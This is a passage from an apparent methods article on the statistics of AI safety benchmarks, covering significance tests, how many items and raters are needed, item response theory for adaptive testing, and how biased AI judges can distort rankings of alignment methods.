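A paired permutation test swaps the labels A and B at random on each item and counts how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the real one. With one pass/fail score per method per item, it is the same as McNemar's test, apart from the randomness of the shuffles. It also works for graded scores, such as harm ratings from 1 to 5, and for failure rates averaged over several responses to each item. As in the swap method, the labels on all rewordings of one scenario should be swapped together. The randomised Tukey HSD test extends this idea to more than two methods and can handle both kinds of score.

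The paired t-test is also suitable for graded scores if there are a reasonable number of items. Sakai cites a comparison by Smucker, Allan and Carterette, who found little practical difference between the t-test, the bootstrap and the permutation test on retrieval data. They preferred the permutation test, partly because it does not assume that the topics are a random sample. They also argued that researchers should stop using the Wilcoxon and sign tests.

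This conflicts with the advice of Otero and colleagues. For safety scores, there is good reason to side with Smucker and colleagues, because a method that is slightly better on most items but catastrophic on a few can come out ahead in a Wilcoxon test despite having the worse average. If the benchmark ranks methods by average score, the test should compare averages too. With pass/fail scores, the Wilcoxon test reduces to a sign test and has no advantage over McNemar's.

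### Missed differences

Corrections for multiple comparisons reduce false positives but also miss more real differences. Suppose the true gap between A and B is four points. By the bell-curve approximation, 200 items give a significant result about 38% of the time when A and B are tested alone, but about 6% of the time when they are one of 45 pairs in a Tukey test. The scores put A and B in the right order 95% of the time in both cases, so low discriminative power doesn't mean that the order is wrong.

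McKechnie, McDonald and Macdonald (2025), in *Measuring Hypothesis Testing Errors in the Evaluation of Retrieval Systems*, counted missed differences when cheaper relevance judgments replace human ones. They had Llama 3, an open language model, judge documents for two TREC collections, and then tested every pair of submitted runs with the randomised Tukey HSD test. They took the results based on human judgments as correct:

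| | 2019 collection | 2020 collection |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of runs | 465 | 1,711 |
| Significant with human judgments | 173 | 714 |
| Missed with AI judgments | 85 | 384 |
| False positives with AI judgments | 0 | 3 |
| Kendall's tau between the two rankings | 0.845 | 0.855 |

The AI judgments almost never produced a false positive, but they missed about half of the significant differences found with human judgments. Neither the high tau nor the near absence of false positives would have revealed this. The human-based results also contain errors and come from a limited number of topics, so the counts show only how far the AI judgments fell short of the human ones. They don't show how many real differences either kind of judgment missed.

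Comparing discriminative power alone can hide the problem completely. In another example from McKechnie and colleagues, a set of cheaper judgments had a tau of 0.92 and exactly the same discriminative power as the human ones, because its ten false positives and ten missed differences cancelled out. They recommend reporting a figure that reflects both errors, such as balanced accuracy, which averages the share of significant pairs that stay significant and the share of non-significant pairs that stay non-significant. For the Llama 3 judgments it was 0.75 and 0.73, where guessing would give 0.5.

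The same check would work for a safety benchmark. Researchers who want to replace human raters with an AI judge could test all pairs of methods with both sets of scores and count the errors in each direction.

### Sharp separation in the wrong order

The main objection to discriminative power is that it rewards any consistent difference between systems, even one unrelated to quality. Webber and colleagues give the extreme example of ranking systems by name, which would separate them perfectly.

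A more realistic case is a biased AI judge. Suppose method D really fails on 6% of items and method E on 10%. D's model explains its refusals and names the danger, and the judge mistakes 10% of D's safe responses for harmful ones. It makes no mistakes about E. D's measured failure rate is then 6% + 0.10 × 94% = 15.4%, so E looks safer by 5.4 points. With 200 items, this gap is about 1.6 standard errors even without pairing, which is not significant. With 1,000 items it is about 3.6, so the larger benchmark distinguishes the two methods with high significance but ranks them in the wrong order.

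Sakai accepts the general point, writing that discriminative power measures how consistent a metric is across topics and does not show "whether the metrics are measuring what we want to measure". His definition of a metric excludes ranking by name. A metric may depend only on the system's output and on reference data such as relevance judgments, so a formula that uses the name of the company that produced the output is not a metric.

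That definition helps less with AI judges. Hiding the methods' names doesn't remove a judge's bias against D, because the judge can still recognize D's style of refusal, which is part of the output.

Sakai suggests complementing discriminative power with tests of "predictive power". In these tests, people choose the better of two outputs, and researchers count how often the metric agrees with them. For safety scores, researchers should report that agreement separately for each method, because a judge that is right about 95% of responses overall could still make nearly all of its mistakes on one method.

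A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. Sakai (2016), in *Statistical Significance, Power, and Sample Sizes*, reviewed 1,055 retrieval papers, looking for experiments with too few topics to detect a real difference or so many that even a tiny one would be significant. He found that many of the papers had no significance tests at all.

Sakai has also proposed planning test collections around the width of the confidence interval for the difference between two systems. Unlike a count of significant pairs, the interval shows how large the difference could plausibly be. Its width for a given pair also doesn't depend on which other systems are compared, unless it includes a correction for multiple tests. Adding the three much worse methods from the earlier example to a 200-item comparison of A and B would raise discriminative power to at least 90%, but the interval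 for A and B would still be about 9.5 points wide.

Soboroff (2014) tested confidence intervals on several retrieval collections and found that both standard and bootstrap intervals contained the true average about as often as they should, except when retrieval was extremely poor. On safety benchmarks, standard intervals are also unreliable when failures are rare. If a method fails on one or two items out of 200, a standard interval for its failure rate can extend below zero, and an exact binomial interval is more reliable. No interval corrects for a biased judge. With 1,000 items, the interval for the difference between D and E would run from about 2.5 to 8.3 points in favor of E, although D is four points safer.

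## How many items are enough, and can a chosen few replace many?

A 200-item test has about a 38% chance of detecting the four-point gap between methods A and B. Retrieval researchers' recommendations for how many items are enough range from 25 topics to more than 1,000, mostly because the researchers were answering different questions.

### Why the recommended number of topics rose

The oldest advice was among the most demanding. In a 1975 report quoted by Sakai, Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen held that fewer than 75 topics had no real value, 250 were minimally acceptable, and some purposes needed more than 1,000. Few organizations could pay for that many relevance judgments. TREC, with about 50 topics a year, cost roughly $30 million between 1999 and 2009, according to an estimate cited in Roitero's thesis on cheaper evaluation.

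In 2000 Buckley and Voorhees asked how often the worse system wins, and they set the minimum at 25 topics and called 50 better. In 2008 Webber, Moffat and Zobel asked about statistical power, the chance that a significance test detects a real difference. They concluded that distinguishing TREC systems takes nearly 150 topics, as Roitero and colleagues report.

Sakai then calculated that, for 80% power at the 5% significance level, detecting a ten-point difference in average precision between two systems takes 73 topics, and detecting a five-point difference takes 289. With nERR, an unstable measure that depends on a few highly ranked documents, the same differences take 176 and 702 topics. When ten systems are compared, the figures for average precision rise to 148 and 588. Roitero and colleagues draw the general lesson that a collection needs at least about 200 topics. When they applied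 Sakai's method to their own collections, it often required more topics than the collection contained.

These answers are compatible. Fifty topics are usually enough to rank two clearly different systems correctly, but rarely enough to show that a small improvement is statistically significant. Sakai also points out that his figures guarantee power for any set of systems, so 50 topics can still be enough for a particular pair.

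### The formula for paired differences

The required number of items depends on the significance level, the power and the effect size, which is the true gap divided by the standard deviation of the paired differences. Sakai gives this approximation:

*n* ≈ ((*z*₁ + *z*₂) / effect size)² + *z*₁² / 2

For a test at the 5% level, *z*₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, *z*₂ is 0.84, because 80% of a bell curve lies below the point 0.84 standard deviations above its center. The last term adds about two items to allow for estimating the standard deviation from the data.

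For A and B, the effect size is 0.04 / 0.344, or 0.116, and the formula gives about 580 items. Sakai's table lists 199 topics for an effect size of 0.2, which is commonly considered small. A and B need more items because their effect is little more than half that size, and halving the effect size quadruples the number of items needed.

With one pass/fail score per item, the formula becomes *n* ≈ 7.85 × (*D*/*g*² − 1), where *D* is the share of items on which the two methods differ and *g* is the gap. If *D* stays at 12%, as it is for A and B, different gaps need these numbers of items:

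| True gap | Right order 95% of the time | Significant 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 50 | 140 |
| 4 points | 200 | 580 |
| 2 points | 810 | 2,350 |
| 1 point | 3,240 | 9,400 |

Detecting a significant gap between two methods takes almost three times as many items as ranking them correctly. The ranking is correct if the observed gap is above zero, which happens 95% of the time when the true gap is 1.64 standard errors. The observed gap is significant only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap would fall short half the time, so 80% power requires a true gap of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. With 580 items, A and B are ranked correctly 99.7% of the time. A team that has to pick one of the two methods and loses little by picking the wrong one could reasonably stop at 200 items.

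If A and B were tested on different items, each would need about 880, or 1,760 in total. The variances of the two scores would then add up to 0.12 × 0.88 + 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.179, compared with 0.118 for the paired difference.

The number of items needed depends on the analysis. McNemar's exact test requires roughly 630 items. Comparing A and B as one pair among ten methods in a Tukey test requires nearly 1,200. Estimating the gap to within two points either way, with a 95% interval, requires 1.96² × 0.1184 / 0.02², or about 1,140 items.

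Nobody knows *g* or *D* before running the evaluation. For *g*, researchers should use the smallest gap that would matter to them, because a gap from an earlier small study is likely an overestimate. They can estimate *D* from a pilot, but a small pilot leaves a wide range. If two methods differ on 6 of 50 items, the 95% interval for *D* is 4.5% to 24%, so detecting a four-point gap could require anywhere from about 210 to 1,200 items. Sakai recommends pooling variance estimates from earlier rounds of the same task and using too many topics rather than too few.

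Much smaller sets are enough when the systems' scores are far apart. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models as content moderators on seven benchmarks with about 200 items each. Random subsets of about 100 items per benchmark ranked the models almost identically to the full sets (rank correlation of at least 0.99). But the five ranked models had widely spread F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that accounts for both false alarms and misses), from 0.44 to 0.82, and the subsets still totaled about 700 items.

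### Rare failures

Many safety benchmarks have become so easy that they no longer separate good models. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) found in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* that 67 of 77 models responded safely to more than 95% of the 1,000 human-written attacks in Anthropic Red Team.

A perfect score on a small benchmark does not rule out a meaningful failure rate. If a method's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures on *n* items is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* items without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n* at 95% confidence (the "rule of three"). A perfect score on 200 items is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 1.5%. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes 3,000 items without a failure.

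Ranking two such methods is also difficult. Suppose method F fails on 1% of items and method G fails on 0.2%, and they never fail on the same item. On 200 items, F will fail twice on average, and G will usually not fail at all. G will score better about 76% of the time, the two will tie about 18% of the time, and F will score better about 6% of the time. Even though F fails five times as often as G, the comparison needs about 1,460 items to reach 80% power.

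Standard intervals are unreliable when failures are rare and useless when there are none. If a method has no failures on 50 items, its 95% interval runs from zero to zero, as if it were certain that the method never fails. A method with a true failure rate of 2% will have no failures on 36% of 50-item sets, so the interval will contain the true rate only 64% of the time.

Paired comparisons have the same problem. Suppose two methods differ on 4 of 50 items and one method wins all four. The standard interval for the gap runs from 0.5 to 15.5 points, which looks significant, but McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.125. Exact methods are the safer default on a benchmark of a few hundred items or fewer. The number of items on which the methods differ matters most, and even a benchmark of 2,000 items might have only four.

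### Items that are variants of one another

All the calculations so far assume the items are independent. Many benchmarks contain groups of related items, such as one scenario repeated with five different names, or one harmful request placed in five jailbreak templates (standard texts meant to get a model to ignore its rules). If B handles one version better than A, it will probably handle the others better too, so the five items provide less information than five unrelated ones.

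The usual correction divides the number of items by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of items in each group and *r* is the correlation between the paired differences of two items in the same group. Suppose a 200-item benchmark consists of 40 scenarios in five versions each, with *r* = 0.5. The divisor is 3, so the 200 items are equivalent to about 67 independent ones. The standard error for A and B rises from 2.4 to 4.2 points, and the chance of ranking them correctly falls from 95% to 83%. For 80% power, the benchmark would need about 1,740 items, or 350 scenarios. If *r* were 1, the extra versions would add no information, and the 200 items would be equivalent to 40.

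A researcher doesn't have to know *r* in advance. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which take the grouping into account:

1. Subtract the average paired difference from the difference on each item.
2. Add up the results within each scenario.
3. Square these sums, add the squares together, and take the square root.
4. Divide by the total number of items.

When the groups are all the same size, averaging the differences within each scenario and treating the 40 averages as the data works just as well. Both approaches need a reasonable number of groups. A benchmark with 1,000 items from eight templates has, in the worst case, only eight independent observations, which are too few to estimate a standard error well with any formula.

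The relevant correlation is between paired differences, not raw failures. If both methods always fail one scenario and always pass another, their failures are strongly correlated within scenarios, but every paired difference is zero. Variants are also useful for checking, for example, whether a method that refuses a request in English also refuses it in another language, but they shouldn't count as independent evidence about which method is safer overall.

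### Choosing good topics

Most items don't affect how two similar methods rank. Anyone who knew in advance which 24 of the 200 items would separate A and B could run only those and get the same result with about an eighth of the work. A small, well-chosen set may therefore be able to replace a large one.

Guiver, Mizzaro and Robertson (2009), in *A few good topics*, tested whether a few topics could replace many, using a TREC collection of 50 topics. They dropped the worst quarter of the runs, which left 96. For each subset size, they searched for the subsets whose average scores correlated best and worst with the averages on all 50 topics. The best subset reached a correlation of 0.95 with 6 topics, a typical random subset with 22, and the worst with 41.

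The best subset had an unfair advantage because it contained part of the data it was meant to predict. There are also almost 16 million ways to choose 6 topics from 50, so some subsets will match the full set by luck. To check for this, Guiver and colleagues split the runs into two halves, chose topics using one half, and tested them on the other. The chosen subsets nearly always did better than average ones, though by less than before. But TREC groups often submit several variants of one system, and a random split can put some in each half. The chosen topics may therefore have been tested on near-copies of the systems used to choose them.

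Splitting the topics avoids this problem. Guiver and colleagues chose subsets from 25 topics and used them to predict average scores on the other 25. The single best topic achieved a correlation above 0.75, while a random set needed nine topics to reach that level. With larger subsets, chosen topics had only a small advantage over random ones.

When Guiver and colleagues searched one set of 25 topics, the best subset of nine and the best subset of ten had no topics in common. They suggested that topics complement each other, so a topic that predicts poorly alone can still improve a set. Bad topics were more consistent, and it may be easier to identify topics to leave out than topics to keep.

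Stephen Robertson, one of the three, later doubted that the best subsets would carry over to new systems. According to Roitero and colleagues, he questioned how general the finding was in a 2011 paper, and Berto and colleagues re-examined the finding in 2013 and confirmed the original conclusions. Searching for the best subset requires the scores of many systems on all the topics, so it can only save money on later evaluations. Guiver and colleagues used the search to find out how much could be gained from choosing topics well, and did not intend it as a practical method.

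### Hundreds of topics that give the wrong order

Roitero and colleagues repeated the search on collections with 149, 249 and 1,153 topics. The best subsets did even better than in the smaller collection, because there were more topics to choose from. But one of the worst subsets, 250 topics from the largest collection, ranked that collection's 26 runs in largely the opposite order to the full set, with a Kendall's tau of −0.68. On those topics, significant differences between two runs were more often in the wrong direction than in the right one. Another subset of about 500 topics had a tau of zero, no better than a random order.

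The best and worst subsets also overlapped heavily, sharing about 40 topics at a size of 100 in two of the collections. The same 40 topics could therefore produce nearly the right order or nearly the reverse, depending on the other 60.

A random draw would practically never produce such extreme subsets, but less extreme ones are a realistic risk. Among random subsets of 45 topics from the 249-topic collection, the worst 1% had an average tau below 0.6. Benchmark builders also rarely draw items at random. They write them by hand, pick interesting ones or filter them by some rule, so a large number of items doesn't guarantee a representative set. The sample-size formula assumes random items, and by that formula 500 topics would have been more than enough for many of these comparisons.

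Roitero and colleagues tested pairs of runs for significant differences and found that small subsets missed many that were significant on the full set. The best subsets missed fewer than random ones and rarely produced false positives, but they still missed some. These misses make sense because even a subset that preserves the average scores almost perfectly has fewer topics over which to average out the variation.

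They also tried choosing topics without searching through subsets. They grouped topics on which the runs had similar scores and took one topic from each group, expecting this to remove redundancy. At first this did no better than random choice, but it did slightly better after they compressed the scores into a few dimensions.

### Item response theory and adaptive testing

Educational testing offers another approach. Item response theory (IRT) estimates how difficult and how informative each item is, and then uses those estimates when scoring. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a model responds safely to an item is

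*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

Here θ is the model's ability, the theory's term for its overall level of safety. The item's difficulty is *b*, and a model whose ability equals *b* responds safely half the time. The item's discrimination, *a*, determines how sharply the item separates safer models from less safe ones. A model whose ability is one unit above *b* responds safely 73% of the time when *a* is 1 and 95% of the time when *a* is 3.

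The information an item provides about a model is *a*² × *P* × (1 − *P*), where *a* is the item's discrimination and *P* is the model's chance of passing it. For a given *a*, information is highest when *P* is 0.5. If *a* is 1, an item that the model passes half the time provides 0.25 units, and one that it passes 98% of the time provides about 0.02, so it takes about 13 of the easier items to match one of the harder ones. Doubling *a* while *P* stays at 0.5 quadruples the item's information. The standard error of the ability estimate is approximately 1 divided by the square root of the total information from all items.

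Adaptive testing uses this to choose items separately for each model:

1. Fit *a* and *b* for every item, using the responses of many earlier models.
2. Start the new model at an average ability.
3. Give it the unused item that provides the most information at its current estimate.
4. Update the estimate and repeat, until the standard error is small enough or the budget runs out.

Choosing harder items could reduce the number needed to compare A and B. If every item on their benchmark had *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, A's failure rate of 12% would correspond to an ability of 1.99, and B's 8% to 2.44. On harder items, with *b* = 2.2, A would fail 55% and B 44%, so the gap would grow from 4 points to about 11. If each method were tested on separate items, 80% power would require about 310 items per method instead of 880.

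This only works if B's advantage carries over to harder items as the formula predicts. A method that mainly teaches a model to recognize blunt requests might be better only on the easy items.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, tried adaptive testing on five benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. After fitting the item parameters to data from more than 3,000 models, they needed only 30 to 89 items per benchmark to test a new model. On a benchmark of science questions, the parameters also worked fairly well for unfamiliar models. Ability was measured on a scale where most models lie between −3 and 3. The average error was 0.084 for models from the population used in the fitting, 0.091 for a family of 321 models left out of it, and 0.126, or 50% larger, for models released later.

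### The test on six safety benchmarks

Spagliardi and colleagues applied the same idea to safety. They used six benchmarks, each with 100 to 11,435 items and results from 29 to 82 models, and reduced every response to safe or unsafe. In each trial, they set aside 10 models at random and fitted the item parameters on the rest. They then ranked the 10 held-out models using a small number of items and compared that ranking with the one based on safety scores from the full benchmark. They averaged the results over 70 to 100 trials.

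They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which compares the models' positions in two rankings and, like Kendall's tau, runs from −1 to 1. The table shows roughly the smallest number of items at which adaptive selection reached 0.90. On SafetyBench it never did, so that row shows where they stopped:

| Benchmark | All items | Items used | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
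| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

On AIR-Bench, six adaptively chosen items ranked the models about as well as several dozen random ones. By 38 items, the two approaches were almost level, at 0.94 and 0.93. Spagliardi and colleagues explain that AIR-Bench has only a few highly discriminating items, so adaptive selection soon runs out of them. Six items may be enough to place a model on a leaderboard, but they cover at most six of the benchmark's 314 risk categories and can't show whether the model gives dangerous advice in the others.

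The method also requires a lot of data before it saves any work. Fitting the AIR-Bench items took about 410,000 responses, from 72 models answering 5,694 prompts each. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend the method for expensive benchmarks that will be used to test many models over time, and advise running the whole benchmark for one-off evaluations.

On HarmBench, random items did as well as chosen ones. A single model's score on 17 random items can easily be off by 10 points, so a correlation of 0.92 suggests that most of the models were far apart to begin with. On SafetyBench, random items were clearly better, reaching a correlation of 0.90 with about 556 items. One likely reason is that only 29 models had been tested on SafetyBench, which left 19 for fitting two parameters for each of 11,435 items. With so little data, many items will look highly discriminating by luck, and adaptive selection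 will pick those items.

Spagliardi and colleagues also argue that IRT can separate models whose safety scores are bunched near 100%. On Anthropic Red Team, scores of 95.7% and 99.9% corresponded to abilities nearly five units apart. But the formula stretches the scale near the top, so a small difference in score there always becomes a large difference in ability. On 1,000 items, those two scores mean 43 failures and 1 failure, which is a clear difference without any model of the items. Two methods with 1 failure and 2 failures would also appear to differ in ability, but we would have almost no evidence about which is safer.

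### What the results leave open for close variants

Alignment researchers usually compare several methods on one base model, and the results on the six benchmarks are weak evidence for that case. Each trial ranked 10 models drawn from a varied pool. When models vary widely, Spearman's correlation, like Kendall's tau, can be high even if some close models are ranked in the wrong order. If the 10 models formed five pairs of close variants, and a small set of items reversed the order within each pair but made no other errors, Spearman's correlation would still be 0.94, higher than any of the adaptive results in the table.

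The item parameters may not suit close variants either. An item can have high discrimination because models with safety training pass it and models without that training fail. If A and B both start from a model that already passes, the item is useless for comparing them. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that the parameters describe a particular population of models and are not fixed properties of the items. Their random splits also put relatives of held-out models in the fitting data, much as Guiver and colleagues' random splits did with TREC runs.

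Adaptive testing may also be too imprecise to separate similar methods. Even with item parameters estimated from thousands of models, Li and colleagues' ability estimates were off by around 0.1 on average, and two methods applied to the same base model could easily differ by less than that. Adaptive testing also gives each model different items, and in Li and colleagues' experiments, the tests of two models shared only 11 to 23% of their items. The ability estimates account for differences in difficulty, but researchers can't compare the models directly on most items. A fixed subset allows that comparison, and Spagliardi and colleagues found that fixed subsets chosen with IRT did nearly as well as adaptive ones on most benchmarks.

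The ranking on the full benchmark may also owe something to luck, which a good subset would reproduce.

A more relevant experiment would apply 10 or 20 alignment methods to one base model. Researchers would fit the item parameters on models from other families, choose a subset of items, and test every aligned model on both the subset and a large set of new items. They could then count how often the subset ranked two methods in the wrong order when their scores on the large set differed by two, four or eight points, and compare this with random subsets of the same size.

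## How many raters are needed, and can an AI judge replace them?

The calculations so far assumed that nearly every grade was correct. Scorers make mistakes, however, and two careful people often grade the same response differently. Information retrieval researchers have studied such disagreement since the 1960s and found that it rarely changes which system scores higher, but the reasons for this apply only partly to safety benchmarks.

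### Assessors who disagree but rank systems alike

The best-known evidence comes from Voorhees (2000), *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*. At the fourth Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), the person who wrote a topic also judged which documents were relevant to it. For each topic, Voorhees had two more assessors rejudge up to 200 of the relevant documents and 200 of the non-relevant ones. Fourteen assessors took part, according to *Experiment 1*, a NIST slide about the study.

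The assessors disagreed a great deal. Overlap is the number of documents that two assessors both call relevant, divided by the number that at least one of them does. The topic's author had an overlap of 0.42 with one of the other two assessors and 0.49 with the other. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) explains why these figures are too high. The sample contained 91% of the documents the author had called relevant but only 14% of the rest, so it left out most of the documents that only the other assessor would have called relevant. The estimated overlaps for all the judged documents are about 0.30 and 0.35.

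Voorhees then built alternative sets of judgments by choosing one of the three assessors for each of the 48 usable topics, and drew 100,000 such sets at random. She added the original set and two combined ones, which counted a document as relevant if any assessor accepted it (the union) or only if all did (the intersection). She ranked 33 systems with each set. The average Kendall's tau between rankings was 0.938, which means that two sets put about 3% of system pairs in opposite orders on average. The ranking was also stable at the sixth TREC, where a team from the University of Waterloo supplied the second set of judgments for 74 systems.

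One reason is that each document gets a single judgment, which applies to every system that retrieved it. If an assessor wrongly rejects a document that two systems both ranked third, both lose the same credit and the difference between them doesn't change. Similarly, a strict assessor lowers every system's score on a topic. Effects that don't cancel tend to average out over dozens of topics and many assessors. *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results* (Saracevic, 2008) describes a 1992 study by Robert Burgin in which four sets of judgments gave noticeably different results on many individual queries but not on the average over 100.

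A safety benchmark has less of this protection. Each method's model writes its own response, so a mistake in judging method A's response has no matching mistake for method B's. If one AI judge scores every item, the benchmark also lacks the variety of TREC's 14 assessors, who had different habits.

### Where the stability failed

Saracevic found only seven studies of how disagreement affects rankings, and not all of them found that rankings stayed completely stable. In a 1979 study of seven ways to represent documents, the ranking held with one exception. Another study compared two techniques on just seven queries, and their order depended on which judgments were used. In a third study, from 2001, Voorhees found that systems ranked differently when only highly relevant documents counted, but this changed the standard for relevance rather than testing disagreement about how to apply it.

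The choice of assessors also matters. Peter Bailey and colleagues found that subject experts produced similar rankings whether or not they had written the topics, but assessors without expertise produced a different one. In simulations by Ben Carterette and Ian Soboroff, the ranking stayed stable when assessors accepted too few documents but was disrupted when they accepted too many. Relevant documents are rare, so even a small rate of wrong acceptances can outnumber the correct ones. Failures are also rare on many safety benchmarks, so a scorer that flags too much could disrupt rankings in a similar way.

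*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) repeated Voorhees's test on a modern collection with 43 topics. Eight retrieval researchers, two for each topic, graded documents on a four-point scale. The topics were bare search queries with no description of what the searcher wanted. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one annotator imagined a patient's sibling who wanted to know what to expect, and the other imagined a medical reader who already knew the definitions. Agreement was low, with Fleiss' kappa ranging from 0.17 to 0.28 across four groups of annotators, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Yet the average tau was 0.897 when the sets mixed old and new judgments, and 0.879 between the original ranking and rankings based only on the new ones.

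The exceptions were mostly systems built on large language models or trained to imitate them. Some pairs that included such a system often swapped ranks despite a large gap in scores. Runs that used GPT-4o to reorder the results of a keyword search fell significantly in rank under the new judgments. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development on the same collection have fitted some systems to the opinions of its original assessors. Disagreement between assessors cancels out only if it affects all systems alike, and a system fitted to one assessor's opinions can lose more than others when the assessor changes. The same would be true of an alignment method tuned against a particular AI judge.

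### Random error and method-dependent error

Suppose a scorer misses a share *m* of true failures and wrongly flags a share *f* of safe responses. A method with a true failure rate of *p* then gets a measured rate of

*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

If *m* and *f* are the same for both methods, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (1 − *m* − *f*). With *m* at 20% and *f* at 5%, the four-point gap between A and B shrinks to three points, but B stays ahead. The errors make the evaluation less sensitive, and using more items makes up for that.

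More items don't help when the error rates depend on the method, as the comparison of D and E showed. There the judge wrongly flagged safe responses, but missed failures can also reverse an order. Suppose a judge never flags a safe response, but misses 50% of A's failures and 20% of B's. On 1,000 items, the results would be:

| | True failures | Share missed | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 120 | 50% | 60 |
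| **B** | 80 | 20% | 64 |

A now looks slightly safer, although it fails 1.5 times as often, because the judge is 1.6 times as likely to catch a failure by B. A much smaller bias can reverse the order when the failure rates are closer. If A failed on 9% of items and B on 8%, a judge that caught 80% of A's failures would reverse the order if it caught more than 90% of B's.

### Judges swayed by an apology

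An AI judge can miss more of one method's failures than another's because of how the responses are written. Language models usually apologize when they refuse, so an apology is a good sign of a safe response, but a judge that relies on it can miss cases where the model apologizes and then complies.

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 AI judges for this weakness, using 576 prompts on subjects such as self-harm and misinformation and 2,303 pairs of responses from various models. Three people compared the safety of each pair, and their majority vote served as the human verdict. In the first test, each judge compared a response with a copy that had an apology added at the start. The right answer was a tie, since the rest of the response was unchanged. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, rated the apologetic copy safer almost every time. Nine of the 11 judges favored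 the apology by at least 39 percentage points, one was nearly neutral, and one was biased against it by 49 points.

The second test was closer to a real comparison of methods. The judges compared responses from two models, and Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added the apology to all of one model's responses. This raised that model's win rate by 10 to 15 points with five of the judges. If two methods were equally safe but only one made its model apologetic, these judges would clearly favor that method.

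The order of the two responses shifted a judge's win rates by up to 29 points. Researchers can cancel that bias by showing every pair in both orders, but this doesn't remove a bias toward apologies, because the apology is part of the response. Making a response longer without changing its meaning changed win rates by less than 2.5 points, although length is often suspected of biasing AI judges. Larger models were not consistently more robust, and neither were judges that agreed more often with humans. A judge that favors apologies can agree with humans often simply because most safe responses in the test data contained one.

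### Newer tests of safety judges

Those 11 judges are now old, but tests from 2026 also found large errors. Most of these tests concern jailbreaks, which are usually scored by attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared AI judges with human majority votes on 596 responses. A classifier trained for the task found 97% of the harmful responses, and 84% of the responses it flagged were harmful. Three general chat models, prompted to grade the responses, found between 6% and 65% of the harmful ones, and 81% to 94% of the responses they flagged were harmful. For every 100 harmful responses, the classifier would flag about 117 responses, including some harmless ones, and the weakest chat model would flag about seven.

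The direction of the error also varies between studies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against 6,442 human-verified responses from jailbreak experiments and found that standard judges greatly overstate attack success. Across attacks and models, the judges did only slightly better on average than a coin flip, although they had agreed very closely with humans in earlier validation on fixed test sets. An attack can therefore seem to have improved only because judges wrongly count more of its failed attempts as successes.

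*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by contrast, found that its automated setup erred mostly by missing successful jailbreaks. The setup combined three evaluators and agreed with human labels on 89% of 600 examples, but it missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. The miss rate was 33% in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. The false-alarm rate was 4.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and below 3% for every other model.

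An AI judge whose accuracy varies by subject can bias a ranking even if it treats all models alike. Suppose two methods each fail on 10% of items, one only on biology and the other only on cybersecurity. If the judge misses about 33% of biology failures and 11% of cybersecurity failures, with no false alarms, the measured failure rates would be 6.7% and 8.9%, so the first method would look safer.

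*MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks spread over several conversation turns, found direct evidence that a judge's accuracy depends on the model it grades. It compared two AI judges with human labels on responses from five models. GPT-4.1-mini's agreement with the human labels was especially low on DeepSeek and Qwen3. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, marked many harmless answers as unsafe.

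Some judges disagree because they apply different standards, as Khan and Hadfield-Menell's five scorers did. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes the same about common jailbreak evaluators and compares six of them. Researchers therefore must choose one definition before they count errors.

### More ratings or more items?

When human raters make random mistakes, a researcher can pay several people to grade each response or spend the same money on more items. Suppose raters misgrade 5% of responses at random, in either direction. For methods A and B, the bell-curve approximation gives these chances of the right order:

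| Items | Ratings per response | Total ratings | Right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 400 | 88% |
| 200 | 3 (majority vote) | 1,200 | 94% |
| 600 | 1 | 1,200 | 98% |

With perfect grading, 200 items would rank the methods correctly 95% of the time, so three ratings per response remove most of the effect of grading mistakes. But tripling the number of items helps more, because it reduces both rater noise and the variation between items. Even if raters misgraded 20% of responses, 600 items with one rating each would give the right order 84% of the time, compared with 81% for 200 items with three ratings each.

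Retrieval researchers reached a similar conclusion about how to use assessors' time. Sanderson and Zobel estimated that assessors who judged each run's top 10 documents instead of its top 100 could cover between 357 and 454 topics with the effort usually needed for 50. They also expected assessors to find more relevant documents this way, since those are concentrated near the top.

The table assumes that new items cost nothing beyond the ratings. An item may instead be a long scenario that an expert spends a day writing, and extra ratings are then the cheaper way to reduce noise. If researchers average the ratings, the best number per response is approximately

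√((rater variance / item variance) × (cost of an item / cost of a rating)).

Here the rater variance is the part of the paired difference's variance that comes from one round of ratings, meaning one grade for each method's response. The item variance is the rest. The cost of an item includes running both methods on it, and the cost of a rating covers one full round. When 5% of grades are wrong at random, the two variances for A and B are almost equal, at about 0.095 each. One rating per response is then best if an item costs as much as a round of ratings, and three are best if it costs nine times as much.

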